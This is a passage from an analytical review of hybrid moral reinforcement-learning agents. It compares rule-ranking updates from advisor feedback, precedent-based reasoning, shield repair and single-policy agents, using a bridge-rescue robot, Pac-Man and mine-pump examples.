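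The patient in Case 3 had expressed no wish, so the risk rule and the wish rule remain unranked, and the assistant faces a tie in Case 4, when a patient asks it not to intervene. If the patient in Case 3 had also asked not to talk about his family, that request would have triggered the wish rule, and the new risk rule would have outranked it. The assistant would then have had to report the risk in Case 4 despite that patient's refusal of help, only because an earlier patient had asked not to talk about his family.

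The assistant also has to recognise foreseeable harm before it can use the new rule. The Moral Module searches its observations for the facts contained in its rules, and no rule included harm before the criticism. The advisor provides only a name for the fact and one example, which is little information for building a detector.

### How courts rank reasons

Baum and colleagues took the idea for their update from a 2022 paper by the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, who proposed that machines could acquire norms as common-law courts do, with each decision constraining later ones. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, reports that the 2022 paper applied the approach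 to a childcare robot and to choosing between possible recipients of a donor organ.

In the underlying model, a case *c* consists of the facts *X*, the side that won and a rule *r*, whose premise is the court's reason for the decision. Let *V* be any set of facts that favours the winning side and *U* any set that favours the other. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, defines the ranking that the case establishes:

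$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X \;\text{ and }\; \text{Prem}(r) \subseteq V$$

A decision ranks the court's reason, and any stronger reason that contains it, above the opposing reasons present in the case. It does not change the ranking of other considerations that did not oppose the decision. For example, a wish not to talk about family is not a reason against reporting a risk, so a decision to report would not rank one above the other.

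A hybrid agent could adopt the same restraint. The bridge robot already computes which duties conflict in the current state, so it could rank one rule above another only when their duties conflict in that state. This would prevent both of the accidental rankings described above. But the legal model can't simply replace the agent's logic, because it assigns each fact permanently to one of two sides, and whether rescuing conflicts with not pushing depends on the position on the map.

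Courts must also keep their decisions consistent. The usual requirement is that a court may add a decision only if the collection of cases remains free of contradictory rankings (see, for example, *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, 2022). Real collections often contain contradictions already, so Canavotto studies a weaker requirement, under which a new decision must not add more.

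A program can check this quickly. Ten facts on each side give more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto proves that comparisons with earlier decisions are enough. With 50 decisions for each side, the program needs at most 150 comparisons. The bridge agents' update has no such check. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to avoid it at first by using a program with consistent rules as the advisor.

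### How the order can become circular

The algorithm as printed can turn a ranking into a cycle. The derivation below starts from the algorithm's definitions, and nobody has reported observing such a cycle in an experiment.

Suppose the robot already ranks rescue above not pushing. Somebody is drowning near the southern shore, and a pedestrian is at the far end of the bridge. The robot steps onto the near end. This step risks no collision, so the robot detects no conflict and accepts both rules. But the advisor expects it to stay off an occupied bridge and returns (C, B). The robot already has rule 1, so instead of adding a rule, it ranks rule 1 above everything in S*, including rule 2, which means each of the two rules now outranks the other.

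The next time the duties conflict, both rules are triggered and each defeats the other, because the robot can't fulfil both C and R. Therefore

$$\text{Binding}(S) = \varnothing \quad\text{for every scenario } S$$

and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The robot has no duty to either person, the filter blocks nothing, and the delivery policy takes over. If the parcel's route leads across the bridge, the robot pushes the pedestrian in for the sake of the parcel. If it leads elsewhere, the robot leaves the drowning person behind.

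On the basic bridge map, an advisor might never notice the problem, because the delivery and the rescue both require a step south. Once the pedestrian is in the water, the bridge is empty, so the conflict is gone and the duty of rescue applies again. The robot appears to behave correctly to an advisor who puts rescue first.

More criticism would not break the circle, because the algorithm adds rankings but never removes any. In the conflict, the robot acts on the empty scenario, so if it received (R, D) again, it would have no rules to rank rescue above. Somebody would have to edit the order by hand. The circle is a counterexample to Dargasz's claim that the update guarantees that the robot's reasoning will match earlier feedback in all future situations with the same morally relevant facts.

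The transitive closure can make matters worse. Three criticisms might rank rule 1 above rule 2, rule 2 above rule 3, and rule 3 above rule 1. Without the closure, a conflict between any two of these rules still has a winner. The closure adds the reverse of each ranking, so none of these conflicts has a winner.

Dargasz's program differs from the printed algorithm here. According to the thesis's implementation chapter, the robot ignores a criticism if it already recognises the duty and has learned a strategy for fulfilling it. It would therefore have ignored the advisor's objection to entering the bridge, and no circle would have formed. The program stores the rules as a graph and the rankings as data on its edges, but the chapter describes no check for circular rankings.

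A circle can still form in another way despite the exception. When a stronger rule defeats a duty, the robot no longer treats that duty as binding, so it does not disregard criticism about it. Suppose the robot pushes a pedestrian into the water to reach a drowning person, and the advisor objects because the robot had time to wait one step. Because the robot was acting on rule 2 alone, it now ranks rule 1 above rule 2, but it also keeps the old ranking, and together the rankings form a circle.

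Even an advisor with consistent views can cause this. The advisor may give top priority to not pushing people, while the robot has accidentally learned the opposite. The advisor will then object the first time the robot pushes someone, and that objection completes the circle instead of correcting the ranking.

Contradictory precedents do less damage in court. Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permitted decision, however inconsistent the earlier cases are. If those cases rank two reasons both ways and the new case has no other relevant facts, the court may decide for either side, whereas the robot with the same contradiction loses both duties.

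Under the legal model, an advisor could also change a decision without contradicting an earlier one. In one of Canavotto's examples, a court is not allowed to decide for the defendant because of one fact alone, but it may do so because of that fact combined with another. The bridge advisor could similarly give "somebody is on the bridge and the drowning person has time" as the reason for not pushing. This would create a new rule that ranks above rule 2, while rule 2 would still rank above rule 1, so the order would contain no circle. But the bridge agents accept only a single label as a reason, and they have no label for the time left. GRACE can combine facts in a reason, so its advisor could make this correction, provided the agent can estimate how much time is left.

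### Finding the layer at fault

Jahn and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a wrong action in GRACE, only one of which is a problem with the rules. Either the permitted set was wrong, or the learned layer chose an action outside it and the Guard failed to stop it. The Moral Module receives the criticism first. Since it has access to what it permitted, it is supposed to determine which explanation applies and notify the module responsible.

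In Case 3, it does this by checking whether the action type the advisor asked for was in the permitted set. It wasn't, so the module revised its rules. Suppose the improved assistant later tries to report a risk by calling a wrong number, and the Guard lets the call through. "Report the risk" was in the set this time, so the criticism goes to the learned layer and the Guard. Both results are right, but the same check can mislead in other cases:

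| What happened | Requested type permitted? | Where the check sends the criticism | Actual source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector missed a drowning person | No | Rules | Detector |
| The advisor and the Guard disagree about what counts as "do not push" | Yes | Learned layer and Guard | Meaning of the action type |
| The set also permitted something the advisor rejects | Yes | Learned layer and Guard | Rules |
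| A sound rescue attempt failed by chance | Yes | Learned layer and Guard | None |

When the detector misses someone, the criticism leads the robot to add a rule it already has. If the robot detected the pedestrian on the bridge, it may also, without good reason, rank rescue above not pushing. The detector stays the same, so the robot will miss the next person under the same conditions.

An advisor is even less able to correct a false alarm. Feedback has to name a neglected moral duty, and a robot that abandons its parcel to search empty water hasn't neglected one. For the same reason, an advisor can't withdraw a rule. If the advisor once names B instead of D as the reason for a rescue, the robot gains the rule B → R and may start a rescue whenever somebody crosses the bridge. The advisor can only add a stronger rule that sometimes defeats this one.

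Disagreement about an action type arose in Dargasz's experiments, where the advisor's interpretation of both duties differed from the networks'. The advisor's criticism went to the reasoning unit, which could only disregard it because its reasoning was already correct. Since the criticism never reached the networks, the robot would behave the same way next time and be criticized again.

GRACE would send this criticism to the learned layer and the Guard, which is closer to the source. But neither of GRACE's two explanations would fit the Guard's assessment, in which the permitted set was right and the action complied with it. The criticism shows that the advisor did not count one action in one state as "do not push". It doesn't show where the boundary lies, for instance whether the robot may enter when the pedestrian is about to step off. Jahn and colleagues mention that in a more advanced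 version, the advisor might also settle disputes between the modules about what norms and action types mean.

In Case 4, the permitted set is too wide because it lets the assistant either report the risk or respect the patient's wish. If the assistant stays silent and the advisor objects, the check finds "report the risk" in the set and treats the rules as correct. But the learned layer chose a permitted option, and the Guard correctly allowed it. The fault is that the rules don't rank the risk against the wish. To detect this, the Moral Module would also have to check whether the action fitted another permitted type.

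An advisor can also mistake bad luck for a fault. Dargasz placed the robot in the bridge dilemma 1,000 times on a map where a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The robot always gave priority to the rescue and arrived in time in 761 episodes. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it arrived in time in 413. An advisor who judged it by results would have criticised it in hundreds of episodes where it had followed the required rule. The bridge advisors avoid this by judging each action in the state where the robot took it, but a human who has just watched somebody drown may find that difficult.

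### What the advisor would have to report

To make the fault identifiable, the advisor would have to add several things to GRACE's triple:

- the relevant facts as the advisor saw them, including any false alarm;
- any permitted option that should have been excluded, and the duty that outranks it;
- an example of a step that would have satisfied the expected action type;
- whether the objection is to the step itself or only to its result.

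The agent would need to record its own labels, the permitted set, the action the learned layer proposed and the Guard's verdict. The record needs the proposed action because the Guard may suggest an alternative, so the advisor may be criticising a different action from the one the learned layer first chose.

With this information, the agent could compare the facts before changing any rules. If the advisor saw somebody in the water and the detector didn't, the agent should not revise its ranking. But the advisor may be mistaken, since an advisor may also see only part of the state. Dargasz's program avoids disputes about the facts by giving the advisor and the agent the same labels.

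If the agent and the advisor agree on the facts, the agent can check whether the requested type of action was permitted. If it wasn't, a rule or a ranking is missing. If it was, the agent can check whether the action it took fitted another permitted type that the advisor rejects, in which case a ranking is also needed. If the Guard counted the action as the requested type, the agent and the advisor disagree about what that type means. If none of these is the case, the learned layer proposed a forbidden action and the Guard failed to block it.

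One fault can hide another. A robot without a duty of rescue never activates its rescue network, so a badly trained network goes unnoticed. The advisor's first criticism correctly adds the missing rule, but the network's fault becomes visible only the next time somebody falls in.

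## Changing one layer without retraining the other

The obvious way to repair a hybrid agent is to replace the faulty part and keep the rest. Dargasz tried this in two experiments. Both kept the robot's rules but changed the map, so a network trained on the old map no longer worked.

### Moving the danger and moving the obstacle

One experiment started on a map with two bridges and a dangerous spot on the southern shore. Dargasz trained the rescue network for 7,000 episodes, the delivery policy for 3,000 and the risk network for 50,000 one-step episodes. In 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered every parcel and made 536 rescues after 537 falls. Dargasz then moved the dangerous spot to the upper part of the right bridge and tested the same robot.

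The other experiment started on the map where an immobile person blocks the left bridge. The delivery policy had trained with the filter on, so it used the right bridge. Dargasz then moved the person from the left bridge to the right one.

| Change to the map | Networks replaced | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot moved | None | 1,000 | 0 | 99 |
| Dangerous spot moved | Rescue | 1,000 | 0 | 417 |
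| Person moved to the right bridge | None | 1,000 | 438 | – |
| Person moved to the right bridge | Risk | 586 | 0 | – |
| Person moved to the right bridge | Risk and delivery | 1,000 | 0 | – |

After the dangerous spot moved, 396 people fell in and the old robot rescued only a quarter of them. It kept heading for the old spot, probably because its rescue network had learned the path there as part of its strategy. A new rescue network, trained for another 7,000 episodes, solved the problem, and the other two networks needed no changes. The thesis reports 417 rescues but only 396 falls for the new network, which is impossible because the robot can't rescue more people than fall in. The count of falls is the same as in the previous test, so it may be a copying error. The new network's exact success rate is unknown, but the number of rescues more than quadrupled.

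Moving the obstacle caused more trouble. The old risk network had been trained without anyone standing on the right bridge, so it rated the crossing as safe. The robot pushed people in 438 times without detecting any conflict, although the rule against pushing was in place throughout.

A new risk network stopped the pushing, but the delivery policy still steered the robot toward the right bridge. With that route blocked, the robot wandered into the water when it started on the northern shore. It missed 414 deliveries, close to the earlier count of 438 pushes, presumably because the same starting positions led to the right bridge in both tests. Dargasz then retrained the delivery policy under the new filter, and the robot delivered all 1,000 parcels.

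Dargasz points out that training the networks on a varied enough set of maps could have prepared them for changes like these. The experiments therefore show that a designer can replace some networks and keep others, but not that these changes made replacement necessary.

### Why a new constraint affects more than a new goal

Dargasz expects the same pattern when the robot learns a new rule. A new moral goal, such as rescue, would need one new network. A new moral constraint, such as not pushing, would need a risk network and would also disrupt the delivery policy. The experiments only moved hazards under existing rules and did not test this prediction, but the reasoning behind it applies generally.

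A moral goal interrupts the delivery policy only temporarily. After the rescue, the policy has the same steps available as before, and they lead to the same places. It doesn't account for the time that future rescues will take, but it can still reach the destination. This depends on being trained from the positions where a rescue might end, and Dargasz had trained it from random positions. A policy that had always started from the same tile in training might not reach the destination after a rescue.

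A moral constraint leaves the delivery policy in control but removes some of its steps. The policy can stay as it is if the filter never has to intervene:

$$\pi(s) \in A_{\text{perm}}(s) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ reaches}$$

If the best policy without a constraint already satisfies that constraint, it remains the best policy after the constraint is added. A designer can check this before retraining by running the old policy and counting how often the new filter would block it. Even a policy that is sometimes blocked may not need retraining, because the next-best action is often good enough. The vegan rule interfered with a Pac-Man policy that had learned to hunt ghosts, but Pac-Man still won almost as often as before.

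A new constraint can also make the networks for moral goals outdated. This follows from Dargasz's definitions, though the thesis does not discuss it. Only the step chosen by the rescue network counts as rescuing. If that network learned its routes before the ban on pushing was added, it may choose an occupied bridge even when a free one would do. The robot then detects a conflict between its duties, and if rescue ranks higher, it pushes somebody in unnecessarily. To prevent this, the designer would have to retrain the rescue network too.

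The effect of removing a rule depends on the rule. Removing the duty of rescue leaves the rescue network unused. If the ban on pushing is removed, the delivery policy may keep taking a detour it no longer needs, because it never learned the shorter route.

Some rule changes require no training. Reversing the priority between the duty to rescue and the duty not to push only changes which one prevails when they conflict. A new rule may also need no training if it requires something the robot can already do. If the advisor adds a duty to rescue drowning animals, the network that rescues people could carry it out, provided the same strategy works for both. Dargasz's program trains a separate network for every rule, but the thesis proposes writing rules that specify the type of action separately from whom it concerns, so that the program could reuse the network.

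When a rule does need a new network, one criticism can add the rule, but the network needs thousands of episodes of practice. Dargasz avoided this delay by training all the networks before the robot learned its rules, which required knowing in advance which duties the advisor would name. The thesis proposes a program that would classify each new duty as a goal or a constraint, create the component it needs and train it alongside the others. Nobody has built this version, which would also have to handle the period when the robot has a duty but hasn't yet learned to fulfil it.

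### Replacing the rules at run time

The normative supervisor makes it easy to change the rules without retraining the policy, because the policy doesn't encode them. Neufeld explains that the supervisor uses only the facts it receives from the agent and the information encoded in the norms, and could work with other kinds of agents. The Pac-Man experiments by Neufeld and colleagues in effect tested swapping rules, since they used one policy, trained on the game score, with every set of rules.

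The supervisor can therefore enforce a new rule immediately, but the agent's success at its task still depends on what the policy has learned, as Pac-Man's losses under the ban on power pellets showed. A designer who uses Neufeld's precomputed table of violations must also rebuild it for the new rules.

Changing a rule is harder after a designer has compiled the norms into temporal logic. Neufeld's example is a merchant that must be environmentally friendly. At first, only picking up wood counts as deforestation, and the merchant may do it if it carries none. The designer then decides that cutting wood from a tree counts as well. The supervisor needs one more norm saying so and an extension of the permission. With temporal logic, the designer has to rerun an expensive program that derives the formula, and then reconfigure whatever enforces it. Part of the new formula is

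$$G\big(\textit{at\_tree} \wedge \textit{has\_wood} \rightarrow \neg(\textit{at\_tree} \wedge X\,\textit{at\_wood})\big)$$

where X means "in the next state". The formula can't mention the action of cutting, so it describes cutting as a move from a state with a tree to a state with wood. A merchant carrying wood would therefore also break the rule by walking from a tree to a neighbouring tile where wood already lay on the ground.

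### Switching norms on and off

Restraining bolts shape a policy through rewards attached to temporal formulas. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* keeps the rules separate from the agent by letting the authority that imposes them describe the world with its own features, which can differ from the agent's. But the rules still influence the agent through training, so changing them normally means retraining it.

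Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, avoid some of this retraining by learning a separate estimate for each norm. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. Their bolts penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance, because an agent can comply with a conditional norm just by never triggering it, and might prolong its run to keep collecting the reward. At time *t*, the agent takes the action that maximises

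$$Q(s,a) + \sum_i r_i\, f_i(t)\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Here *Q* is the estimate for the task, and *Qᵢ* is minus the expected number of violations of norm *i*, with later violations discounted. The weight *rᵢ* sets the penalty, and *fᵢ*(*t*) is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 while it is suspended. Suppose an action would earn 5 extra points but has 0.5 expected violations of a norm with weight 20. The agent avoids it because the penalty is 10. If somebody suspends the norm, the penalty disappears and the agent takes the action.

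One test of the switch used a merchant that must not take wood from trees. An exception lets it take wood when it carries none, but takes effect only after 15 time steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

The method can switch a norm on or off only if the agent has already learned an estimate for it. Suspending a norm can also make the other estimates outdated. For example, a shortcut might cross two forbidden tiles in a row. If the agent learned its task estimates while the ban was in force, its estimate for entering the first tile may be based on turning back afterward. The shortcut would then still look worthless after the ban was lifted. The merchant's exception concerned a single action, so the test would not have revealed this problem.

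Finding the weights can also take a lot of time and memory. For two conflicting norms on the merchant's small map, it took about two and a half hours and somewhat less than 256 gigabytes of memory. Suspending a norm may require repeating the last part of the calculation, but not the most demanding part.

When Neufeld and colleagues scaled the bolts up to deep learning in 2026, they dropped the separate estimates because standard deep reinforcement learning software didn't support them. Instead, they trained new policies for each set of norms, using a single reward with penalties. Training a policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. To choose the penalties, they tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five policies for each combination, which amounts to about 2,500 hours of computing for a set that needed 20 million steps per policy.

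The retrained agents complied better. Under the vegan rule, they ate 0.005 to 0.009 ghosts per game, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for agents with the supervisor, even though the supervised agents played in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. But the learning methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building the norms into the policy.

### Repairing rules when their assumptions fail

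Sometimes a rule needs to change because the world no longer matches what its designer assumed. In Dargasz's second experiment, the assumption that the right bridge was clear existed only in the risk network's weights, so no component could detect when it stopped being true. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) expresses such assumptions as formulas that a program can monitor. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for which programs can compute shields efficiently. Under a GR(1) specification, the agent must meet certain guarantees if the assumptions about its environment hold.

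Their simpler example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas:

$$G(\textit{highwater} \rightarrow X\,\textit{pump}) \qquad G(\textit{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\textit{pump})$$

The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no defined behaviour. The repair then works as follows:

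1. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, it works out how the environment could force a failure. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees until a shield is possible.

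In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane, and the learned policy stays the same. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption, then tested them in a mine that violated it. Agents with the old shield never met the repaired guarantees, while those with a shield that repaired itself during the test always did, for about the same average reward (−765 compared with −747). A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also met the guarantees but earned −1,018, so keeping the learned policy improved the reward.

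They also tested the method on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to reach divers without running out of oxygen. The original shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The old shield failed every time, while the adaptive one always kept the submarine from running out. The agent's reward fell from about 225 in training to 59 in the test. For an agent that had the repaired shield from the start, reward fell from 262 to 76, so most of the loss probably came from the harder game and not from changing the shield.

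Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is achievable and consistent with the events that broke the old one, and that the repair never makes the assumptions or guarantees stricter. But the theorem does not determine which guarantee to weaken. In the mine, a specification that allowed pumping despite methane whenever the water was high would meet the same formal conditions. The published repair instead risks a flood to avoid an explosion. In *Seaquest*, the repair protects the submarine's oxygen and weakens the requirement to reach some of the divers.

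These are choices about priorities, which Dargasz's design would leave to the advisor. A hybrid agent could use the monitor to detect that an assumption had failed, then ask the advisor which duty to relax. The weakened formulas are readable, so the advisor could at least review a repair afterwards. The agent would still need a safe way to wait for an answer, since the water keeps rising while a pump is paused.

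### Changing only what the policy has learned

When the rules are right but a network misinterprets them, the repair should leave the rules unchanged. For example, Dargasz's robot would need a different reward to learn to stay off an occupied bridge, as the advisor wants. Because the advisor was a program, Dargasz could have copied its definitions into the reward, but the design is ultimately meant for human advisors, who have no program to copy from.

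Dargasz's proposal to learn the reward from the advisor's feedback relies on a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In a common version, a person compares two recorded courses of action, σ₁ and σ₂. The program looks for a reward function *R* that makes the person's choices likely under the formula

$$\Pr(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

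One recording might show the robot waiting on the shore until a pedestrian has crossed, and the other might show it following closely behind without touching them. If the advisor usually prefers the first recording, the program learns to give waiting a higher reward. A reward difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the advisor prefers the recording with the higher reward. After retraining, the risk network would treat entering an occupied bridge as a violation, and the rule "if B, do not push" would stay unchanged.

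Each comparison would have to concern only one duty. If the advisor preferred a recording in which the robot pushes a pedestrian to reach a drowning person, and the program trained the risk network on that judgement, the network could learn that pushing is safe. The priority of rescue would then be hidden in the network as well as written in the rules, and an overseer who later reversed the ranking in the rules would not remove it from the network.

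The thesis also suggests combining feedback with its other proposal, which derives the reward from a temporal formula. The designer would start with a formula and refine it in response to criticism. For example, the designer might begin with "never push anyone" and replace it with "never enter an occupied bridge" after the advisor objects. Unlike a learned reward, the revised formula would be open to inspection. Dargasz has tested neither approach.

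Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations In Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also keep the obligations fixed and change the policy. They use a deontic logic at design time to check whether a policy conflicts with the agent's obligations. They then start from a reference policy and modify it to remove the conflict.

Even a correction to one network can affect another. If the risk network learns to keep the robot off occupied bridges, the filter will block more steps, so the delivery policy may have to learn new routes.

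## The argument for keeping the layers separate

If replacing one part of a hybrid agent can disrupt the others, a designer may prefer a single-policy agent, trained on a weighted sum of task reward and moral reward. Jahn and colleagues argue against such agents because of what they call the *flattening problem*, in which the task, the norms and the way of combining them all end up inside one function π.

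Proponents of separate layers argue that working out how to reach a goal and working out what one ought to do are different kinds of reasoning, and that merging them hides the grounds for a decision. They also argue that norms left implicit in a policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, give people affected by a decision nothing specific to challenge, and can't be checked without checking the whole policy.

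### How well the claims hold up

The claim about kinds of reasoning draws on *normative pluralism*, the view that agents face several sorts of "ought" (instrumental, moral, legal) that no single decision procedure can easily unify. A consequentialist would object that if outcomes make acts right, finding the right act is the same sort of problem as finding the fastest route, with different values attached. Dargasz replies that philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be restated in terms of outcomes, so choosing a purely reward-based design means taking a side in that dispute.

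That reply is fair, but a difference in kind doesn't show that an agent needs two modules. A robot takes one step at a time, so something has to combine the oughts. GRACE uses the norms to restrict the options and the task to choose among the rest, which is also a single procedure, and a debatable one. The boundary between norms and task is also blurry, since a therapy assistant that ignores a suicidal patient both breaks a norm and does its job badly. The other four claims are a better basis for keeping two layers.

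Hybrid agents also hide many of the grounds for their decisions. Marra and colleagues point out that an explanation read off the symbolic part is faithful to that part's computation, but doesn't explain how a network produced the symbols. A single policy can also show some of its grounds. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rewards for different goals separate in a vector, to make ethical trade-offs explicit. An overseer could then see that a robot expected a high delivery reward and a low rescue reward, but not why one should outweigh the other. "Rule 2 defeated rule 1" is at least a statement that somebody can dispute.

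People can direct a complaint at a specific rule. They can also contest a single policy, but the designer then has to turn a complaint about one case into a number whose effect depends on everything else in the environment.

Checking the rules separately has a clear advantage when there are few of them. The bridge robot's reasoning has only five cases, which an overseer can go through by hand: nobody in danger, somebody on the bridge, somebody drowning, both with compatible duties, and both with conflicting duties. The symbolic layer can also reject an action outright, whereas rewards, as Marra and colleagues note, only encourage compliance and permit trade-offs. But checking the rules eliminates only one class of fault, and sound parts don't guarantee a sound agent. Marra and colleagues list as an open research problem the question of when guarantees about components extend to the complete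 system, and those guarantees are conditional to begin with.

Whether implicit norms are more brittle is a question for experiments, and Dargasz ran some.

### The ethical weight

The single-policy agent in these experiments follows a method from Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. It starts with three rewards: *R*₀ for the task, *R*ₙ for violations (never positive) and *R*ₑ for praiseworthy acts (never negative). A policy is *ethically optimal* if it earns the highest possible expected total of the two moral rewards. The agent trains on

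$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

and an algorithm looks for the smallest *ethical weight* *w* at which every policy that maximises *R* is also ethically optimal. Any standard learning algorithm can then do the training. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues promise value-aligned behaviour only where such behaviour is possible.

An example shows why the weight has to be large. Suppose the robot is one step from its destination, delivering ends the episode, and somebody is in the water behind it. Delivering now earns 1. Turning back would complete the rescue on the tenth step and the delivery on the twentieth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot turns back only if

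$$0.9^{9}\,w + 0.9^{19} > 1$$

which requires a weight above 2.23. With a lower weight, the policy that earns the most reward leaves the person in the water.

On the basic bridge map, the algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 when the robot could start anywhere. The state that required the highest weight was one where the robot was about to deliver and had to turn back. Dargasz reports training the agent with a weight of 3.45, which is slightly below the 3.56 needed for the guarantee, unless one of the two figures is a misprint.

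The weight determines only how morality compares with the task. The designer still assigns the values for a rescue and a push, again 1 and −1, so "ethically optimal" means optimal on the designer's scale.

### The two agents on the bridge

Dargasz tested both agents for 1,000 episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Single-policy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
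| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed | 44 | 0 |

Neither agent missed a rescue. The single-policy agent made more rescues because it had learned where the second pedestrian always falls in and waited there. The reason-based agent often delivered its parcel before the fall, which ended the episode.

The pushes are the more serious difference. When a pedestrian blocked the way to a drowning person, the reason-based agent pushed through. A push would have lowered the single-policy agent's reward by 1 and a short delay lowered it very little, so that agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

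Dargasz responds that the single-policy agent had learned the wrong lesson. Every drowning took exactly 15 steps, and even without seeing the timer, the agent could learn from its rewards that a short delay never led to a death. The advisor is not supposed to know the drowning time, and without that knowledge it is reasonable to rank the rescue first. That ranking also works in places where people drown sooner, but a habit of waiting may not.

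This is a good warning about an agent trained in one unchanging world, but a much weaker objection to single policies in general. Training with varied drowning times would remove the regularity, as Dargasz acknowledges. The advisor's ignorance is also an assumption. A human advisor would know that most people can stay afloat long enough for somebody to step aside, and would probably teach the robot to wait. The robot's conflicts came largely from counting only the fastest step as a rescue, so the 44 pushes are evidence against that definition more than against having two layers.

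Dargasz also objects to scoring the reason-based agent by its totals of rescues and pushes. The agent isn't built to maximise returns, so these totals are the wrong test of whether its actions are justifiable. One alternative is the *Ethical Turing Test*, in which human observers judge an agent's decisions, ideally with its reasoning on display. Dargasz still allows that bad results, such as harm to people in the water, may give the advisor grounds to reconsider a ranking.

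### Should the rules ignore probabilities?

The reason-based agent's ranking stays the same however likely the drowning person is to die. Dargasz made drowning random and did 1,000 runs at each level of risk. In these runs, a collision threw the pedestrian into the water only half the time. The last column is a rough estimate from the results. It assumes that the bridge clears after one step, so waiting gives the person in the water one more chance of drowning.

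| Risk of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes | Rescues lost by waiting one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 | about 76 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 | about 79 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 | about 124 |

(The thesis prints 10% beside the second result, but the surrounding text shows that it means 11%. Its appendix also lists a larger map for these runs, although the text says that only the randomness changed.)

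If the estimate is roughly right, the ranking looks bad. At a 10% risk, the robot pushes 456 people into dangerous water to gain about 76 rescues. At 30%, it still pushes in more than three people for every rescue gained. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of rushing, because a robot that has pushed somebody in stops to pull them out first.

Dargasz defends the fixed ranking by appeal to *moral robustness*, which requires morally significant changes in behaviour to be proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. An agent that maximises reward can violate this. If it earns 1 per rescue and loses 0.17 per push, with no discounting, the figures in the table imply that it would wait at a 10% risk and rush at 11%. Rushing gains 0.076 and loses 0.078 at 10%, but gains 0.079 and loses 0.078 at 11%. Nobody who chose 0.17 would have intended the difference between 10%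 and 11% to be morally significant.

But the requirement applies in both directions. A rise from 10% to 30% is surely morally significant, and the reason-based agent doesn't respond to it at all. When the only options are to wait or to go, any agent that responds to risk has to switch somewhere. Dargasz concedes the point and compares it to the charge of fanaticism against moral theories that forbid breaking a rule even to prevent a catastrophe. The proposed remedy is to put the readable threshold in a rule about priorities and let the advisor decide whether probabilities should count at all. This is a sensible design, but adopting it means giving up the claim that ignoring outcomes is an advantage.

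A separate layer can also work with degrees. *Mechanical Conscience* describes a filter that measures how badly an action violates each norm, weights the norms by importance and adds up the result as Ψ. It then replaces the proposed action *u*₀ with

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \Big[\lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u)\Big]$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 3, the limit is 1, and Ψ is the excess over the limit. With η = 2, the filter slows the robot to 2, which is still too fast. It takes η = 4 to bring the speed down to 1. The filter is separate from the policy and takes account of severity, but it is back to trading violations against something else at a rate that somebody chose. Its advantage over a single policy is that an overseer can change the rate without retraining.

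### When the task should come first

Both agents rank morality strictly above delivering the parcel. Dargasz questions this ranking with a map where somebody is stuck in the water but can't drown. The robot can go directly to them or take a slightly longer route past the delivery point. Both agents went directly, though many people would accept the detour, since the person is in no danger and the robot's job is to deliver parcels.

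The single-policy agent could learn the detour with a smaller weight, but the weight is deliberately set large enough to prevent this. The reason-based agent would need rules that treat the delivery as a reason too, which Dargasz thinks the framework could accommodate. An advisor could then rank the parcel above a rescue only when the rescue isn't urgent, whereas a smaller weight would affect every situation.

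When the single-policy agent was placed next to the destination on this map, it walked around the delivery tile, because delivering would have ended the episode and lost it the reward for the rescue. Dargasz attributes this to the training setup, not the type of agent, and a robot that made repeated deliveries would not have this incentive.

### Changing and enlarging the map

Dargasz also moved the hazards under the single-policy agent, with the same two changes that had defeated the reason-based agent's old networks. The results before any retraining were:

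| Change to the map | Reason-based agent | Single-policy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot moved | 99 rescues in 396 episodes with a fall, no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 such episodes, 7 pushes |
| Person moved to the other bridge | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes |

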